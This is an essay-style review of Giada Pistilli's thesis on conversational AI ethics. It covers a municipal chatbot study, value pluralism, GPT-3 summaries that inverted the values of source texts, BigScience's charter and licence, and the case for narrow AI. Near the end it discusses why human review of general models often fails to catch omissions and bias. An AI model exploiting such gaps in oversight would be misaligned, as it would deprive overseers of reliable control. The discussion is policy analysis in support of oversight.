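# Giada Pistilli's doctoral thesis on the ethics of conversational AI

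## The thesis and the chatbot fieldwork behind it

*For an ethics of conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the doctoral thesis of Giada Pistilli, an Italian philosopher who works in France. It examines the ethics of conversational agents, or chatbots, which exchange written or spoken messages with people in ordinary language, and of large language models, the systems behind most current chatbots. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict language, which lets them produce it. Pistilli wrote the thesis in English at Sorbonne Université in Paris between November 2019 and March 2024. Anouk Barberousse, a philosopher of science, supervised it at Sciences, Normes, Démocratie, a laboratory the university shares with the CNRS, France's national research centre.

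The French government was already interested in the ethics of conversational AI when Pistilli began her thesis. In July 2019, the prime minister asked the national ethics committee to examine digital technology, starting with medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and conversational agents. A pilot committee on digital ethics took up the work, and the members present unanimously approved its opinion on chatbots, CNPEN's *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021).

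Pistilli makes three claims in the thesis's abstract. The first is that philosophers should work with engineers and other scientists, because they understand the ethical problems of AI better together than apart. The second is that the people who build a system should use applied ethical frameworks to set its aims at the outset, and keep adapting those frameworks as problems arise in development and use. The third is that narrow AI should come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people can more easily oversee a narrow system and keep it under technical control. The claims here come from the abstract, while the arguments and evidence for them come from articles and interviews that Pistilli published in the years around the thesis.

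Applied ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with concrete practical questions. An ethical framework is a stated set of values and principles that people use to choose a system's aims and to judge them. A project may also put its values into an ethical charter, a document that its members agree to work by. Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and can't be reduced to one. If it is true, agreement on a charter will be hard to reach.

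Narrow AI means a system built for a defined task in a defined setting. AGI means AI whose abilities extend beyond any particular task or domain, though definitions vary, and Pistilli (2022), in *What lies behind AGI*, describes the term as disputed between marketing and research. A general-purpose model is one that a company offers for an open-ended range of tasks, and such models already exist. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, with more or less human direction, and unlike a conversational agent, it need not talk to anybody.

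Pistilli describes the case for narrow AI as "grounded in hands-on, interdisciplinary research", a phrase that reflects her jobs. In Liquori's *Interview with Giada Pistilli*, she says she learned to do empirical philosophy while writing a master's thesis on AI in the service of the community. That work led her to a company that hired her on an industrial doctoral contract, under which a firm employs the candidate and a university laboratory supervises the research. According to her online CV, the company was Les Petits Bots, where she was a research engineer from October 2019 to May 2022 and led a team of developers and designers working on ethical recommendations for French local governments' chatbots. She then became principal ethicist at Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to build, train and share machine-learning models.

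### One question, one answer

The first of these jobs led to *La logique algorithmique confrontée à l'organisation de l'administration publique française* (2021), a short article in the journal *Giornale di Filosofia* on what happens when a French public body installs a chatbot. (Pistilli's own list of publications dates it to 2022.) Pistilli starts from the familiar complaint that French administration is too complicated, and cites figures showing that between 2002 and 2020 the country's articles of statute law rose from 52,207 to 86,521 and its articles of regulation from 161,995 to 236,781. Officials have to keep up with all this, and according to Pistilli they do so largely alone, using personal notes and asking a colleague when they get stuck, so what they know may vary from one official to the next.

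Pistilli distinguishes two kinds of digitisation, which governments like to prescribe as a cure, and argues that one of them makes things worse. "Complexifying" digitisation adds software to existing procedures without changing them. Her example is the personnel software of a social-insurance body. The human resources department knows the subject and the IT department knows the software, but they share neither a language nor a set of skills, and can end up in conflict. "Simplifying" digitisation starts with what the citizen needs and only then turns to how the service should be organised, which may well mean rebuilding it.

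Pistilli argues that a chatbot on a town hall's website can belong to the second kind, though it looks like the first, one more layer on top of everything else. The argument depends on how this sort of chatbot worked. It drew its answers from a knowledge base, a store of questions and answers that the officials had to supply themselves. It relied on supervised learning, in which people give the software examples along with the right result, and it covered one specialised domain.

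If staff give a question several answers in such a knowledge base, or enter the same question more than once, the chatbot doesn't answer it. In a footnote, Pistilli attributes this to the "confidence score". Systems of this type typically score how well each entry fits the incoming message, and reply only if the best score is high enough. When two entries match the same question, neither may score high enough. The officials therefore had to settle their disagreements with one another before the chatbot would work.

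The best example is a question any eighteen-year-old might ask, about what help the local authority offers towards a driving licence. When staff came to answer it for the knowledge base, which had room for only one answer, they realised that three different public services were in charge of the subject and that each had its own answer. Nobody had needed to notice this before, because a resident who telephoned would have heard whatever the official on the line believed and would have had no reason to call again.

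The chatbot has room for only one answer, but that answer may be wrong. Pistilli does not report which answer the staff chose, or how. If each of the three services ran its own grant, the correct entry would list all three. If two of the answers were out of date, the correct entry would leave them out. A hurried team might simply keep the answer from the most insistent department. The chatbot would run equally smoothly in every case because it only requires the answer to be consistent, so people have to check its accuracy some other way.

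Pistilli's other way is a feedback loop. Officials write the entries, residents ask the chatbot questions in their own words, and the officials use those questions and residents' comments to improve the knowledge base. She contrasts this with an ordinary page of frequently asked questions, where the administration also writes the questions, in its own language, and has little reason to change them. For example, French officials use the word *compétence* to refer to a particular public service, but nearly everyone else takes it to mean know-how. Staff had no reason to question the word until they had to write for a tool that talked directly to residents.

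An *intercommunalité*, a grouping of municipalities that run services jointly, had put the chatbot on its public website. Its president said that some staff were hesitant at first, but that the experience led them to question their vocabulary and the way they explained their work. The president also noticed that staff sometimes found it very hard to give a simple answer to a simple question.

Pistilli connects the loop to "society-in-the-loop", an idea from the researcher Iyad Rahwan. He holds that when an AI system affects people on a large scale, supervision by a few humans is not enough, and the part of society concerned should put its own values into the system. That description seems too grand for this case. Residents contributed questions and wording, while officials still decided what the authority would offer and what the chatbot would tell people about it. Residents have no say over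 who gets help with a driving licence through a loop like this, though officials can use it to learn that people don't understand the word *compétence*.

The basic mechanism is still believable, and anyone who has tried to write a shared manual for several departments will recognise it, but the evidence is thin. Pistilli did the research inside the company that made the chatbot, which she calls "our chatbot" in the article. Her argument relies heavily on one official, whose organisation had agreed to take part. The article doesn't measure how many conflicts staff found or resolved, or whether residents got more correct answers than before. It also makes no comparison with an authority that simply had its departments write a good web page together, which might have revealed the same three answers about driving licences. One case is enough to show that a chatbot can expose this kind of confusion,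 but not that chatbots usually simplify an administration or do it better than a meeting would.

Local authorities still hope that chatbots will make their answers more consistent. Strasbourg's *L'Intelligence Artificielle et le CENR* (2025), a set of slides from a public meeting, lists a chatbot for reception and personnel services that is meant to help harmonise the answers residents and staff receive. The slides give no results.

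The finding may also not hold for newer technology. In Pistilli's example, the three services had to talk to each other because the chatbot stopped answering when its entries conflicted. A large language model can write a fluent reply from three conflicting documents, so nothing obliges the services to talk. Les Petits Bots itself seems to have moved to language models. A customer's testimonial on Polaria's website treats the two names as the same firm, and Polaria's assistant runs on open models such as Mistral and Llama. Pistilli still preferred the older design. In an interview for the telecoms company Orange, *Ethics and AI 2023 heralds a wild west era in generative AI* (2023), she suggested building more closed-system chatbots, as the only way so far "to keep control of content". She also favours narrow AI in the thesis.

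### Philosophers among engineers

The fieldwork is most relevant to the first of the three claims, that philosophy and engineering belong together. Pistilli had to know what a knowledge base is and what happens when two entries compete to understand why three departments could disagree over a driving-licence question. A philosopher writing about "AI in government" from the outside would probably have missed the reason.

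She and Michel Puech, who had taught her applied ethics of technology, edited the journal issue in which the article appeared, and they make the point more generally in its *Introduction*. They complain that hostile criticism of technology still dominates and draws on a small, dated set of references. The contributors who combined criticism with constructive proposals tended to be those with first-hand knowledge of the technology they discussed. Pistilli and Puech suggest that above a certain threshold of technical competence, a person can talk about "the thing itself" and imagine the next step, and has no need to fall back on ready-made narratives.

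They do not say where the threshold lies. Pistilli's own case suggests that it is lower than the ability to build the system, since her curriculum vitae lists "theoretical knowledge and understanding" of machine learning but no programming languages. In a podcast, McInerney and Drage's *Good corporations, AI ethics and value pluralism with Giada Pistilli*, Kerry McInerney recalled a stricter view from a talk at Cambridge by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Asked about working across disciplines, Hinton had replied, as McInerney remembered it, that the only way to understand a brain is to build one. If understanding did require building, the philosopher's place on the team would be hard to defend, so Pistilli needs a threshold that a philosopher can reach by working next to engineers for a few years.

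The other half of the claim is that engineers should not pass for ethicists. In the abstract, Pistilli asks for the disciplines to work together and does not say who may call themselves an ethicist. Elsewhere she is stricter. She co-founded the Collectif des Éthiciens du Numérique, which advises companies on digital projects, and calls it "the first collective of true ethicists", which implies that she thinks some others who use the title are not. She told Liquori that AI ethics is an interdisciplinary field whose bases are "firmly anchored in philosophy". She added that a very high share of the people in it were lobbyists, worked for industries hiding behind a veneer of ethical reflection, or were doing "ethics washing", talking about ethics to improve a company's image. She did not mention engineers as such. She had also taught ethics at an engineering school in 2021 and 2022, which suggests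 she thinks engineers can learn it.

Roughly, she sees engineers as contributing knowledge of what the system does and what they could change. Philosophers bring practice in asking what the system is for, and in noticing when two people use one word for different things. Her example is "value", which means one thing to a philosopher and another to a mathematician, so a team could think it had agreed on a system's values when its members meant different things by the word.

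The chatbot study is a fair argument for philosophers learning the technology, but a weak one for reserving the ethics to philosophers. A good consultant in knowledge management, a field Pistilli draws on in the article, could also have found three answers to one question. The philosophy shows mainly in the order of the questions, which puts the citizen's need ahead of the organisation's habits. A decent designer would start there too, and there were designers on her team.

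### Who pays the ethicist

An ethicist who learns how a product works by joining the company may also acquire reasons to go easy on the product. Unlike a professor with a permanent post, an employee may lose their job for publishing a damning finding.

Pistilli and Puech disclose that one of them works as an ethicist at a company that programs conversational agents, and they acknowledge that contributors who know a technology at first hand may be justifying their own work. They answer that this is not generally the case, and that technical competence better explains the constructive tone. They offer no evidence for preferring that explanation, and both could be true, since someone can understand chatbots well and also be inclined to think well of the one they helped make. The article on French administration raises the same concern, because it reaches a conclusion that a chatbot company would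 be glad to show its customers.

No interviewer seems to have put the objection to Pistilli directly, but her remarks contain parts of a reply. For example, she told Liquori that she came from a very humble family, and that it was "out of the question" to do research and go on living precariously. This is a serious point about who gets to do philosophy, because the field would lose a lot if only people with private means or permanent posts could study these systems. But her point gives an outsider no particular reason to trust the results.

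Pistilli's account also suggests that an ethicist stays honest by working for people who want to hear criticism. In the podcast, Eleanor Drage compared Hugging Face to DAIR, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's institute, as a refuge for people whom big technology companies had unfairly dismissed or bullied out. Pistilli agreed that many of her colleagues had come from such companies, looking for a workplace on a more human scale. She had met some of them through BigScience, an open research project on a multilingual language model. She said that Hugging Face's attention to people and shared values had attracted her.

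That may well be true for as long as they want to hear it. In a conference abstract on philosophy and law, Bella and Pistilli themselves describe in-house ethics as a voluntary step that gives a company a long-term strategy for reliability and reputation. A company can drop a voluntary step when the reputation is no longer worth the effort. A formal remit would help a little, because an ethicist who was overruled could at least point to the job description. In Pistilli and Puech's journal issue, Enrico Panai proposes that organisations appoint an internal officer for data ethics with a defined mission and field of action.

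Pistilli's most useful answer is her practical advice to Liquori, always to have "a base of operability and concrete actions", which amounts to judging an ethicist by what changes. She gave Orange the example of a tool that detects insults. To build it, a developer has to train a model on insults, and somebody else could adapt that model to produce them. In such cases Hugging Face asks the developers to keep the model private. That is a real restriction, but it falls on a user of the platform, and the company loses little by it. A harder test would be whether an employer follows an ethicist's advice when doing so means losing a product or a large contract, and Pistilli describes no such case in the interviews.

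Pistilli said in the podcast that she kept one foot in academia and one in the tech companies. The academic side gave some protection. Les Petits Bots employed her for the first half of the doctorate and Hugging Face for the rest, but a university jury approved the thesis.

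## Whose values a system should follow, and who answers for it

Pistilli's second claim is that philosophers and engineers working together should use ethical frameworks to decide what their system is for, and keep revising those frameworks. This leaves open whose values the frameworks contain. In her papers and interviews, she answers with value pluralism. In the thesis's abstract, she doesn't use that term and asks only that builders involve everyone with a stake in the system, from developers to end users.

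### Several values or several opinions

Value pluralists reject monism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes as the view that there is only one ultimate value, or "supervalue". If that value is pleasure, for example, friendship and knowledge matter only as far as they contribute to it.

Whether people agree about morality doesn't determine whether pluralism or monism is true. Even if everyone agreed, pluralism could be true, because liberty and friendship might still be different goods and people might still have to give up some of one for the other. Universal disagreement is also compatible with monism, since some people might be mistaken.

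Pluralism also differs from relativism, the view that what is right depends on the culture or person judging. Weinstock (1998) explains in *Moral pluralism* that pluralists think there are rational limits on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist can therefore accept liberty and public safety as values but reject racial purity.

Discussions of AI tend to blur these distinctions. AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023), an announcement of an interview with Pistilli, describes value pluralism in AI as "building AI according to the values of different groups of people". That is a proposal about whom to consult, and it doesn't follow from pluralism alone, since a pluralist might consult nobody. A monist might also accept the proposal. One could connect pluralism to consulting different groups by arguing that if there are several real values, any single culture has probably paid more attention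 to some than to others. A system that draws on one culture's texts would then probably neglect something that matters.

### GPT-3's American accent

In *What lies behind AGI*, Pistilli warned that language models could spread a monoculture. Her example was GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. Its training data was 93% English, followed by French at 1.8%, German at 1.5%, Spanish at 0.8% and Italian at 0.6%. She worried that such models might spread the values of the companies that build them, as well as those of the wider culture that dominates the technology, which she took to be American.

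The figure shows that GPT-3 was trained on little French text, but not whose values the English text reflected, since Nigerians and New Zealanders also write in English. Finding that out required examining the model's output.

Rebecca Johnson, then a doctoral student at the University of Sydney, led the study *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022; Johnson, 2026, *Measuring the Machine*). Pistilli was one of its seven authors and had arranged the group's first access to GPT-3. Each author chose texts from countries or cultures they had lived in and in languages they spoke. The texts were public and often famous, and each expressed a clear value that, in many cases, conflicted with majority opinion in the United States.

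The researchers then asked GPT-3 to summarise each text, using two ready-made instructions from OpenAI. One added "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") after the passage, and the other asked for an explanation suited to a second grader, a child of about seven. A good summary keeps the point of the original, so a change of values should be easy to notice.

| Text | Value the researchers found in it | What GPT-3 produced |
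| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian firearms law | Public safety comes before gun ownership | A warning that the law would lead to confiscation of all firearms |
| Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* | Women should not be subordinate to men | A one-line summary calling the text a call for rape |
| Angela Merkel on refugees, 2015 | Rich countries have a duty to take in refugees | Three statements in favour of limiting immigration |
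| A Spanish minister's Pride speech, 2021 | Feminists and LGBTI people support each other | A claim that LGBTI demands are not about equality |
| Malcolm X's "The Ballot or the Bullet" | Revolution is sometimes necessary against prejudice | Repeated statements linking the Democrats to the Ku Klux Klan |

GPT-3 preserved the values in some texts, including a speech by Tarana Burke, who founded the #MeToo movement. It did best on a UNESCO text about AI and climate change, and mostly repeated the input when given a Colombian Indigenous manifesto.

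The study gives good evidence that GPT-3 could reverse the point of a text it was meant to summarise, but weaker evidence that it did so in the direction of dominant American values. In the surveys that Johnson and colleagues cite, 47% of Americans put the right to own guns ahead of controlling them, an average of about 44% distrusted the women's movement, and 32% thought immigration increased unemployment, none of which is a majority. Other figures fit the claim better, such as the 69.5% who preferred freedom to security. GPT-3 may sometimes have picked up the views of a vocal American minority, which would still be an American bias. The de Beauvoir result also depended on a small detail, because the French output changed greatly when the researchers changed the second grader in the instruction from a boy to a girl.

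The researchers reported in 2022 that they ran each test only three to five times. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) re-examined the raw data for a rewritten version, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, and reported six runs for each English text and ten to twelve for the others. They accept that their examples are illustrative and not statistically representative, and compare their method to beachcombing. They argue that even a rare output matters when very many people use a system. That is a fair defence of a study that looks for possible failures, but rare outputs can't establish which culture's values dominate.

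The tests ended in October 2021, and Johnson and colleagues note that the original GPT-3 no longer exists. Developers have since added much more training to steer how models answer, so we can't infer from the 93% figure or these summaries how a current model treats a French or Australian text.

### How BigScience wrote its charter

Pistilli met some of her later colleagues at BigScience, the open research project that built the language model BLOOM. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, more than 1,200 people registered for the project, which had a grant of computing time on a French public supercomputer. The model can produce text in 46 languages. AIhub reports that Pistilli co-chaired the project's working group on ethics and law. The project's ethical charter is the fullest example of what she means by a framework.

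The decision to build the model came before the charter. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience* that early talks about how to use the supercomputer quickly settled on a very large language model. The grant request already named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the driving values. The charter could therefore shape how people built and released the model, but not whether they built one. Read strictly, Pistilli's claim about first aims would require the charter to have shaped that decision too.

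The drafters began with a moral theory. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) explain why they set aside three Western traditions: virtue ethics, which centres on good character; utilitarianism, which seeks the best overall outcome; and deontology, which centres on duties. In their view, all three work towards a unified definition of values, whereas BigScience needed an approach that welcomed differences. They turned to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist even when they conflict, and people with opposing views should confront one another until they find a balance.

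The drafters rejected the Western theories too quickly. According to *Value Pluralism*, deontologists and utilitarians can both be pluralists. W. D. Ross, a deontologist, held that there are several basic duties with no common principle behind them, and Amartya Sen has argued that utilitarians can recognise differences in the quality of goods as well as their quantity. The drafters could have started from Ross. They mostly used harmony as a way of dealing with one another, and even for that they drew on Western philosophy. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) says that the project used techniques from discourse ethics, for which it cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

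For months, participants met live every two weeks and commented in writing between meetings. Akiki and colleagues report that discussions of how to define the values became emotional, and that more people took part once there was a first draft to argue about. The drafters divided the values into intrinsic ones, which matter for their own sake, and extrinsic ones, which serve the intrinsic values. The intrinsic values were inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. The extrinsic values were accessibility, transparency, interdisciplinarity and multilingualism, which was, for example, a means to diversity. Specialists in ethics and law made the final revision, and members adopted the charter through a questionnaire, which reached busy people but left less room for detailed objections.

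This sorting was also meant to make the charter easy to revise, because members could replace a means without giving up the end. They promised to update it when needed. But Akiki and colleagues describe the intrinsic values as "unshakable", which is odd for a pluralist to want in a document that should adapt to new problems. The project also ended in July 2022, the month BLOOM came out, so members had little chance to revise the charter in response to what users did.

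Harmony is a contestable value. The GPT-3 study, which Pistilli co-wrote with Johnson and others, broadly describes collective harmony as a value of Asian countries, alongside individualism in the United States and mateship in Australia. In the same year, she helped make harmony the common ground for everyone's values. Someone who agrees with Malcolm X that injustice can call for revolution has reason to distrust a rule of seeking balance.

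The drafters could reply that harmony is on a different level from other values, since it concerns how people with different values treat one another. That is still a moral position, though a modest one, and it seems reasonable for volunteers who could object or leave. It is harder to justify to the people who will be affected by the finished system but never joined the discussion.

Harmony also provides no ranking of values. When priorities clashed, Jernite and colleagues say, people kept talking until they had dealt with all the major objections, and in a few cases they asked a core organiser to decide. Openness and responsibility clashed over BLOOM, because a model that anyone can download is also available to people who would misuse it. BigScience compromised by releasing it with restrictions on use, which was workable because a release can be more or less open.

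### A headscarf at the school gate

Some choices have no middle option. A 2004 French law forbids pupils in state schools from wearing conspicuous religious symbols. It followed the report of the Stasi Commission, which the state set up in 2003 to examine secularism. Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a passage from that report about how attached French citizens are to secularism. The model produced a summary in which the French government "is not a democracy", fears that Islamism will lead to civil war, and wants to outlaw religious symbols in public places.

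The researchers interpreted this as an American view of religious freedom replacing the French one, which is plausible for the remark about democracy. But they exaggerate the French principle, as the model's summary does, when they say it allows no religious symbols in public space. That goes well beyond the school law, since a woman may wear a headscarf in a French street.

Suppose a pupil asks an education authority's chatbot whether she may wear her headscarf to class, and whether the rule is fair. The first question has a legal answer, which the chatbot should give. On the second, its builders can follow the idea of harmony fairly well by having the chatbot present the case for a classroom free of religious pressure and the case for a girl's freedom to practise her religion, then leave the judgement to her. Both arguments fit in one reply, though somebody still has to choose which comes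 first and whether to write "ban" or "protection".

The head teacher at the school gate has no such option and must either admit the pupil in her headscarf or turn her away. Johnson and colleagues describe this with a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who contrasted the fragmentation of value with "the singleness of decision". Longer discussion may produce a better decision, but the head teacher still has to choose one of the two.

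A relativist could say that the ban is right in France and wrong in the United States, whereas a pluralist can hold that secularism and religious freedom matter in both countries and ask whether France has weighed them well. Pluralism doesn't determine how much weight each value should get, but it helps explain why the losing side still has a complaint after a correct decision. According to *Value Pluralism*, some pluralists think that people can rationally regret even the right choice, because what they gave up was different in kind from what they gained. A school that enforces the law might then owe the pupil a proper explanation and some help with continuing her education. So a framework for a system that handles such cases has to name who decides and who hears the appeal, as well as list the values.

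### From aims to responsibility

Pistilli and colleagues want to find humans who can answer for what an AI system does. They mention the French thinker Jacques Ellul, on whose view, as they read it, some technological systems may escape human control and become moral agents themselves, but they look for responsible people instead. They don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument. It can be reconstructed like this:

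1. A language model can't answer for harm, because nobody can make it pay compensation or hold it to a promise.
2. The people who set a model's aims help to determine what others can do with it.
3. People answer for the results of their choices when they could have foreseen those results and could have prevented or reduced them.
4. The people who set a model's aims can foresee some harmful uses and take steps against them.
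5. They therefore answer for those uses.

BigScience's BLOOM licence is good evidence for the fourth premise. It lists thirteen kinds of forbidden use, including harassment, medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime, so BigScience cannot claim that these uses came as a surprise. The argument does not cover uses that nobody could have expected, and the charter's drafters admit that it is difficult to predict everything people will do with their work. Pistilli thinks prediction is even harder when a model has no defined purpose, which is part of her case for narrow AI.

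The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A user who freely chooses to generate abuse with BLOOM can be fully to blame for it, and the developers can still be to blame for making it needlessly easy. Responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them, so the user's choice does not by itself clear the developers. The argument does not address how much each of them owes the victim.

In BigScience's charter, contributors accept individual and collective responsibility for their work. In the licence, they make users accountable for whatever they generate, provide the model "as is", and disclaim liability to users for damages as far as the law allows. The two documents don't contradict each other, since the charter is about moral responsibility and the licence is about legal liability. Still, a company that lost money through BLOOM would find it hard to rely on the charter in court,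 while the licence, which is easier to enforce, disclaims the contributors' liability.

Pistilli and colleagues defend using separate documents by assigning each a different question. A charter covers how people ought to use a technology, a licence covers how they shall use it, and technical documentation covers how they can use it. The documentation usually includes a model card, which briefly describes a model's intended uses, abilities and limits.

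Pistilli and colleagues use reproducibility, the ability of other researchers to repeat the work, to show how the documents fit together. The charter names it as a value. The licence lets people study and reuse the model. The model card lists the equipment needed, which for BLOOM included 384 high-end graphics processors, so readers can see that few laboratories could repeat the training, whatever the licence permits. They want technical facts like this to give a project's members reason to reconsider how they state their values.

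They also warn against treating legal permission as moral approval. A company that trains a model on artists' pictures without asking them might comply with American copyright law and still wrong the artists. Openness is not enough either, since a company could be fully transparent about collecting all its users' personal data.

### Licences and copies

A licence restrains people only if they respect it or someone can enforce it. Pistilli and colleagues leave enforcement outside their study because the law varies so much by country. In France, for example, a rights holder must choose between suing for breach of contract and suing for copyright infringement. Someone must first discover the misuse, which is hard when a model runs on a private computer. The licensor of BLOOM is "the participants of BigScience", volunteers who would have to agree on a lawsuit and raise the money for it.

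Their best reply is that licences also work as community norms. Software developers widely respect the standard open-source licences. The BLOOM licence obliges anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to pass on the same restrictions, and respecting those restrictions might in time become ordinary good practice. That seems likely enough for universities and established companies, which have reputations and legal departments, but it won't stop someone who downloads a model to harass people.

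The other difficulty is that nobody can recall a released model, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are files that anyone can copy. The BLOOM licence also makes its copyright grant perpetual and irrevocable, subject to its conditions. Another clause reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigScience might manage this on a server it controls, but it has no practical way to reach a copy on someone else's machine.

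This strengthens half of Pistilli's second claim and weakens the other half. If builders can't take a model back, they have more reason to settle its aims and limits before release. But they can't do much to adapt it afterwards, because a revised charter or licence affects only new versions and the people who choose to use them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can change it quickly, but can also decide alone whose values the model will follow. Akiki and colleagues say that BigScience's founders worried about this kind of private control, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm.

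## Why the thesis prefers narrow AI to general AI

Builders can do little about a model once other people have copied it, so the choice of what to build matters more. The thesis's third claim is that narrow AI should take priority over general AI, which Pistilli bases on narrow AI's "enhanced feasibility of ethical oversight and technical controllability". She doesn't need to show that narrow systems are harmless, only that they are easier to oversee and control. She also stops short of calling for a ban on general AI.

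Pistilli had made a fuller argument two years earlier in *What lies behind AGI*, a ten-page article that centres on an unusual definition of AGI. She quotes an ordinary definition, but says she will use the term for AI systems that are "increasingly specialized in precise tasks, specifically in processing natural language", and whose capabilities developers multiply by scaling them up. Taken literally, this is close to the opposite of general intelligence. She seems to mean that a system good enough at language can do almost anything people can ask for in language. Her example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface for virtually any task in English.

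The definition of AGI affects how much the thesis would require of AI companies. Under the ordinary definition, a company could agree that narrow AI should come before AGI and keep selling general-purpose models, arguing that they aren't AGI yet. Under Pistilli's 2022 definition, the thesis's objection already applies to those models. She discussed them again in "The Moral Landscape of General-Purpose Large Language Models", a chapter in *Human-Centered AI* (2024), edited by Régis, Denis and colleagues.

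### From unknown goals to limits

The argument in the 2022 article runs roughly like this:

1. To judge an artefact morally, people need to know its goals.
2. A general-purpose model has no defined goals, and nobody knows the full range of what it can do.
3. People can therefore hardly assess its risks and uses, or control its misuse.
4. Developers should therefore define a model's purpose and limit its capabilities before they build it.

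Pistilli's examples of misuse are modest ones, such as spam, fake product reviews and essays that pupils pass off as their own. She also rejects "I do it because I can" as a justification for building something.

This argument supports setting limits, but it is not enough to justify preferring narrow AI. In the article, Pistilli recommends narrow AI mainly as a way to avoid monoculture, because each community could have a model suited to its own context. She even allows that building an AGI might include setting limits in advance. By the time of the thesis, her reason for preferring narrow systems had become oversight and control.

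The way general models acquire their abilities could supply the missing step. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of AI in policing, explain that developers don't engineer each ability, and that abilities like translation and summarising emerge from the scale of the training. Developers will find it hard to limit a model's abilities in advance if they can't list them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may remove particular abilities, but developers still won't have a complete list of the rest. Anyone who wants the limits in place from the start therefore has a reason to build a system for one defined task.

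### Judging electricity

The premise that moral judgement requires knowing an artefact's goals is too strong, and Pistilli's own article contains a counterexample. She objects that large models depend on crowdworkers, who label data online for very low pay and with few legal protections. Anyone can condemn that without knowing what the model is for. (The complaint doesn't favour narrow AI either. She mentions ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and narrow systems usually need labelled data too.)

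Electricity and computers are a bigger problem for her argument. Neither has a single goal, but governments regulate how people use them, and the rest of us can easily judge those uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) recommends much the same approach for AI. It points out that the law doesn't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. It argues that regulators should usually focus on uses, such as hiring or lending, because the same model can screen tenants and write children's stories, which raise quite different worries.

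Pistilli could reply that we understand electricity much better. A socket supplies the same voltage to a lamp and a kettle, and a telephone carries whatever the caller says. A general model composes the content itself, and its behaviour can change a good deal with the wording of a request, so judging it use by use means testing it again for each use. Relins and Birks add that a new use requires only writing a prompt, so uses can multiply much faster than anyone can test them. Wang and colleagues would also make an exception to their own rule and allow regulation of the technology itself where a risk is severe and plausible, regulation by use is impractical, and the benefits of regulating the technology outweigh the harms.

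Even so, people need to know what a system is for before they can tell whether it is good enough. The rest of the argument depends only on this weaker premise.

### Do behaviour documents supply a purpose?

In one sense a general-purpose model does have a goal, since its developers train it on the precise task of predicting text. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, show that a system's task depends heavily on how it is described. If a social media platform uses a language model to translate messages, the model's use might be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", which means predicting the next small piece of text. They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. This suits Pistilli's argument, because she worries about how many different things customers could ask GPT-3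 to do. She calls such capabilities potentially infinite, but her argument only requires that nobody has a full list of them.

Developers have since written more about how they want their general models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both documents cover, among other things, whose instructions take priority and what a model should refuse to do. Outsiders can compare a model's conduct with these standards, much as a patient can compare a doctor's conduct with a code of medical ethics.

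That is real progress on Pistilli's second claim, but it only partly supplies the missing purpose. A code of medical ethics can leave its purpose mostly unstated because everyone already knows what doctors are for. A model's code has to cover both a pupil's essay and a police report. A rule that the model should be honest applies to both, but it doesn't determine how complete the summary of a witness statement has to be. Someone in the police force has to decide that and then check whether the model meets the standard.

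### What testers can measure

The claim that people can hardly assess a general model has the most evidence. According to Wang and colleagues, developers usually test a narrow system by running it on held-back examples with known answers and counting how often it is right. The test has an obvious target, it covers the kind of input the system will receive, and another team can repeat it. Testers of general models rely more on sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and good scores on these are often only weakly linked to good work at a real job.

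Relins and Birks show what this means for the police. A narrow tool that estimates whether someone will reoffend has an error rate, which analysts can break down by ethnicity or age. A general model might summarise a witness statement without stating anything false and still mislead by leaving out a fact. An officer can reliably catch the omission only by reading the whole statement, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. They conclude that "human-in-the-loop" oversight, in which a person approves each output, is incoherent for many such tasks, because the force cannot both oversee the tool properly and save the work.

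Relins and Birks overstate this a little. Checking is often quicker than writing, and an officer can compare a quotation with the original in seconds. Omissions and slanted descriptions are harder to catch, such as when a model calls behaviour "aggressive" in one group that it would call "distressed" in another. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general models until researchers have developed tests for particular policing tasks.

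Some researchers with other aims agree that narrow systems have an advantage. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, says in passing that domain-specific systems are easier to explain, monitor and regulate. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) is more telling because it argues at book length for moving beyond narrow AI. It still grants that people can audit and certify a well-tuned narrow system, as long as the inputs resemble its training data. A narrow tool may lose much of this advantage if a police force moves it to a very different town.

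### Narrowing a general model

Organizations can also restrict a general model when they deploy it. A town hall, for instance, might give a model only the relevant documents and instruct it to answer only questions about local services. If these restrictions worked, there would be less need to build narrow systems from scratch.

Relins and Birks don't accept that this makes the system narrow. They write that the distinction must follow "the model, not the wrapper", because a model's learned biases and fluent justifications carry over into every product built on it. *Fragile foundations* (2025), a report on the risks of generative AI by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives an example. A chatbot from Austria's employment agency had a clear purpose, but it steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT. The report adds that companies market the models underneath such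 tools as general-purpose, although these models are often poorly suited to general use.

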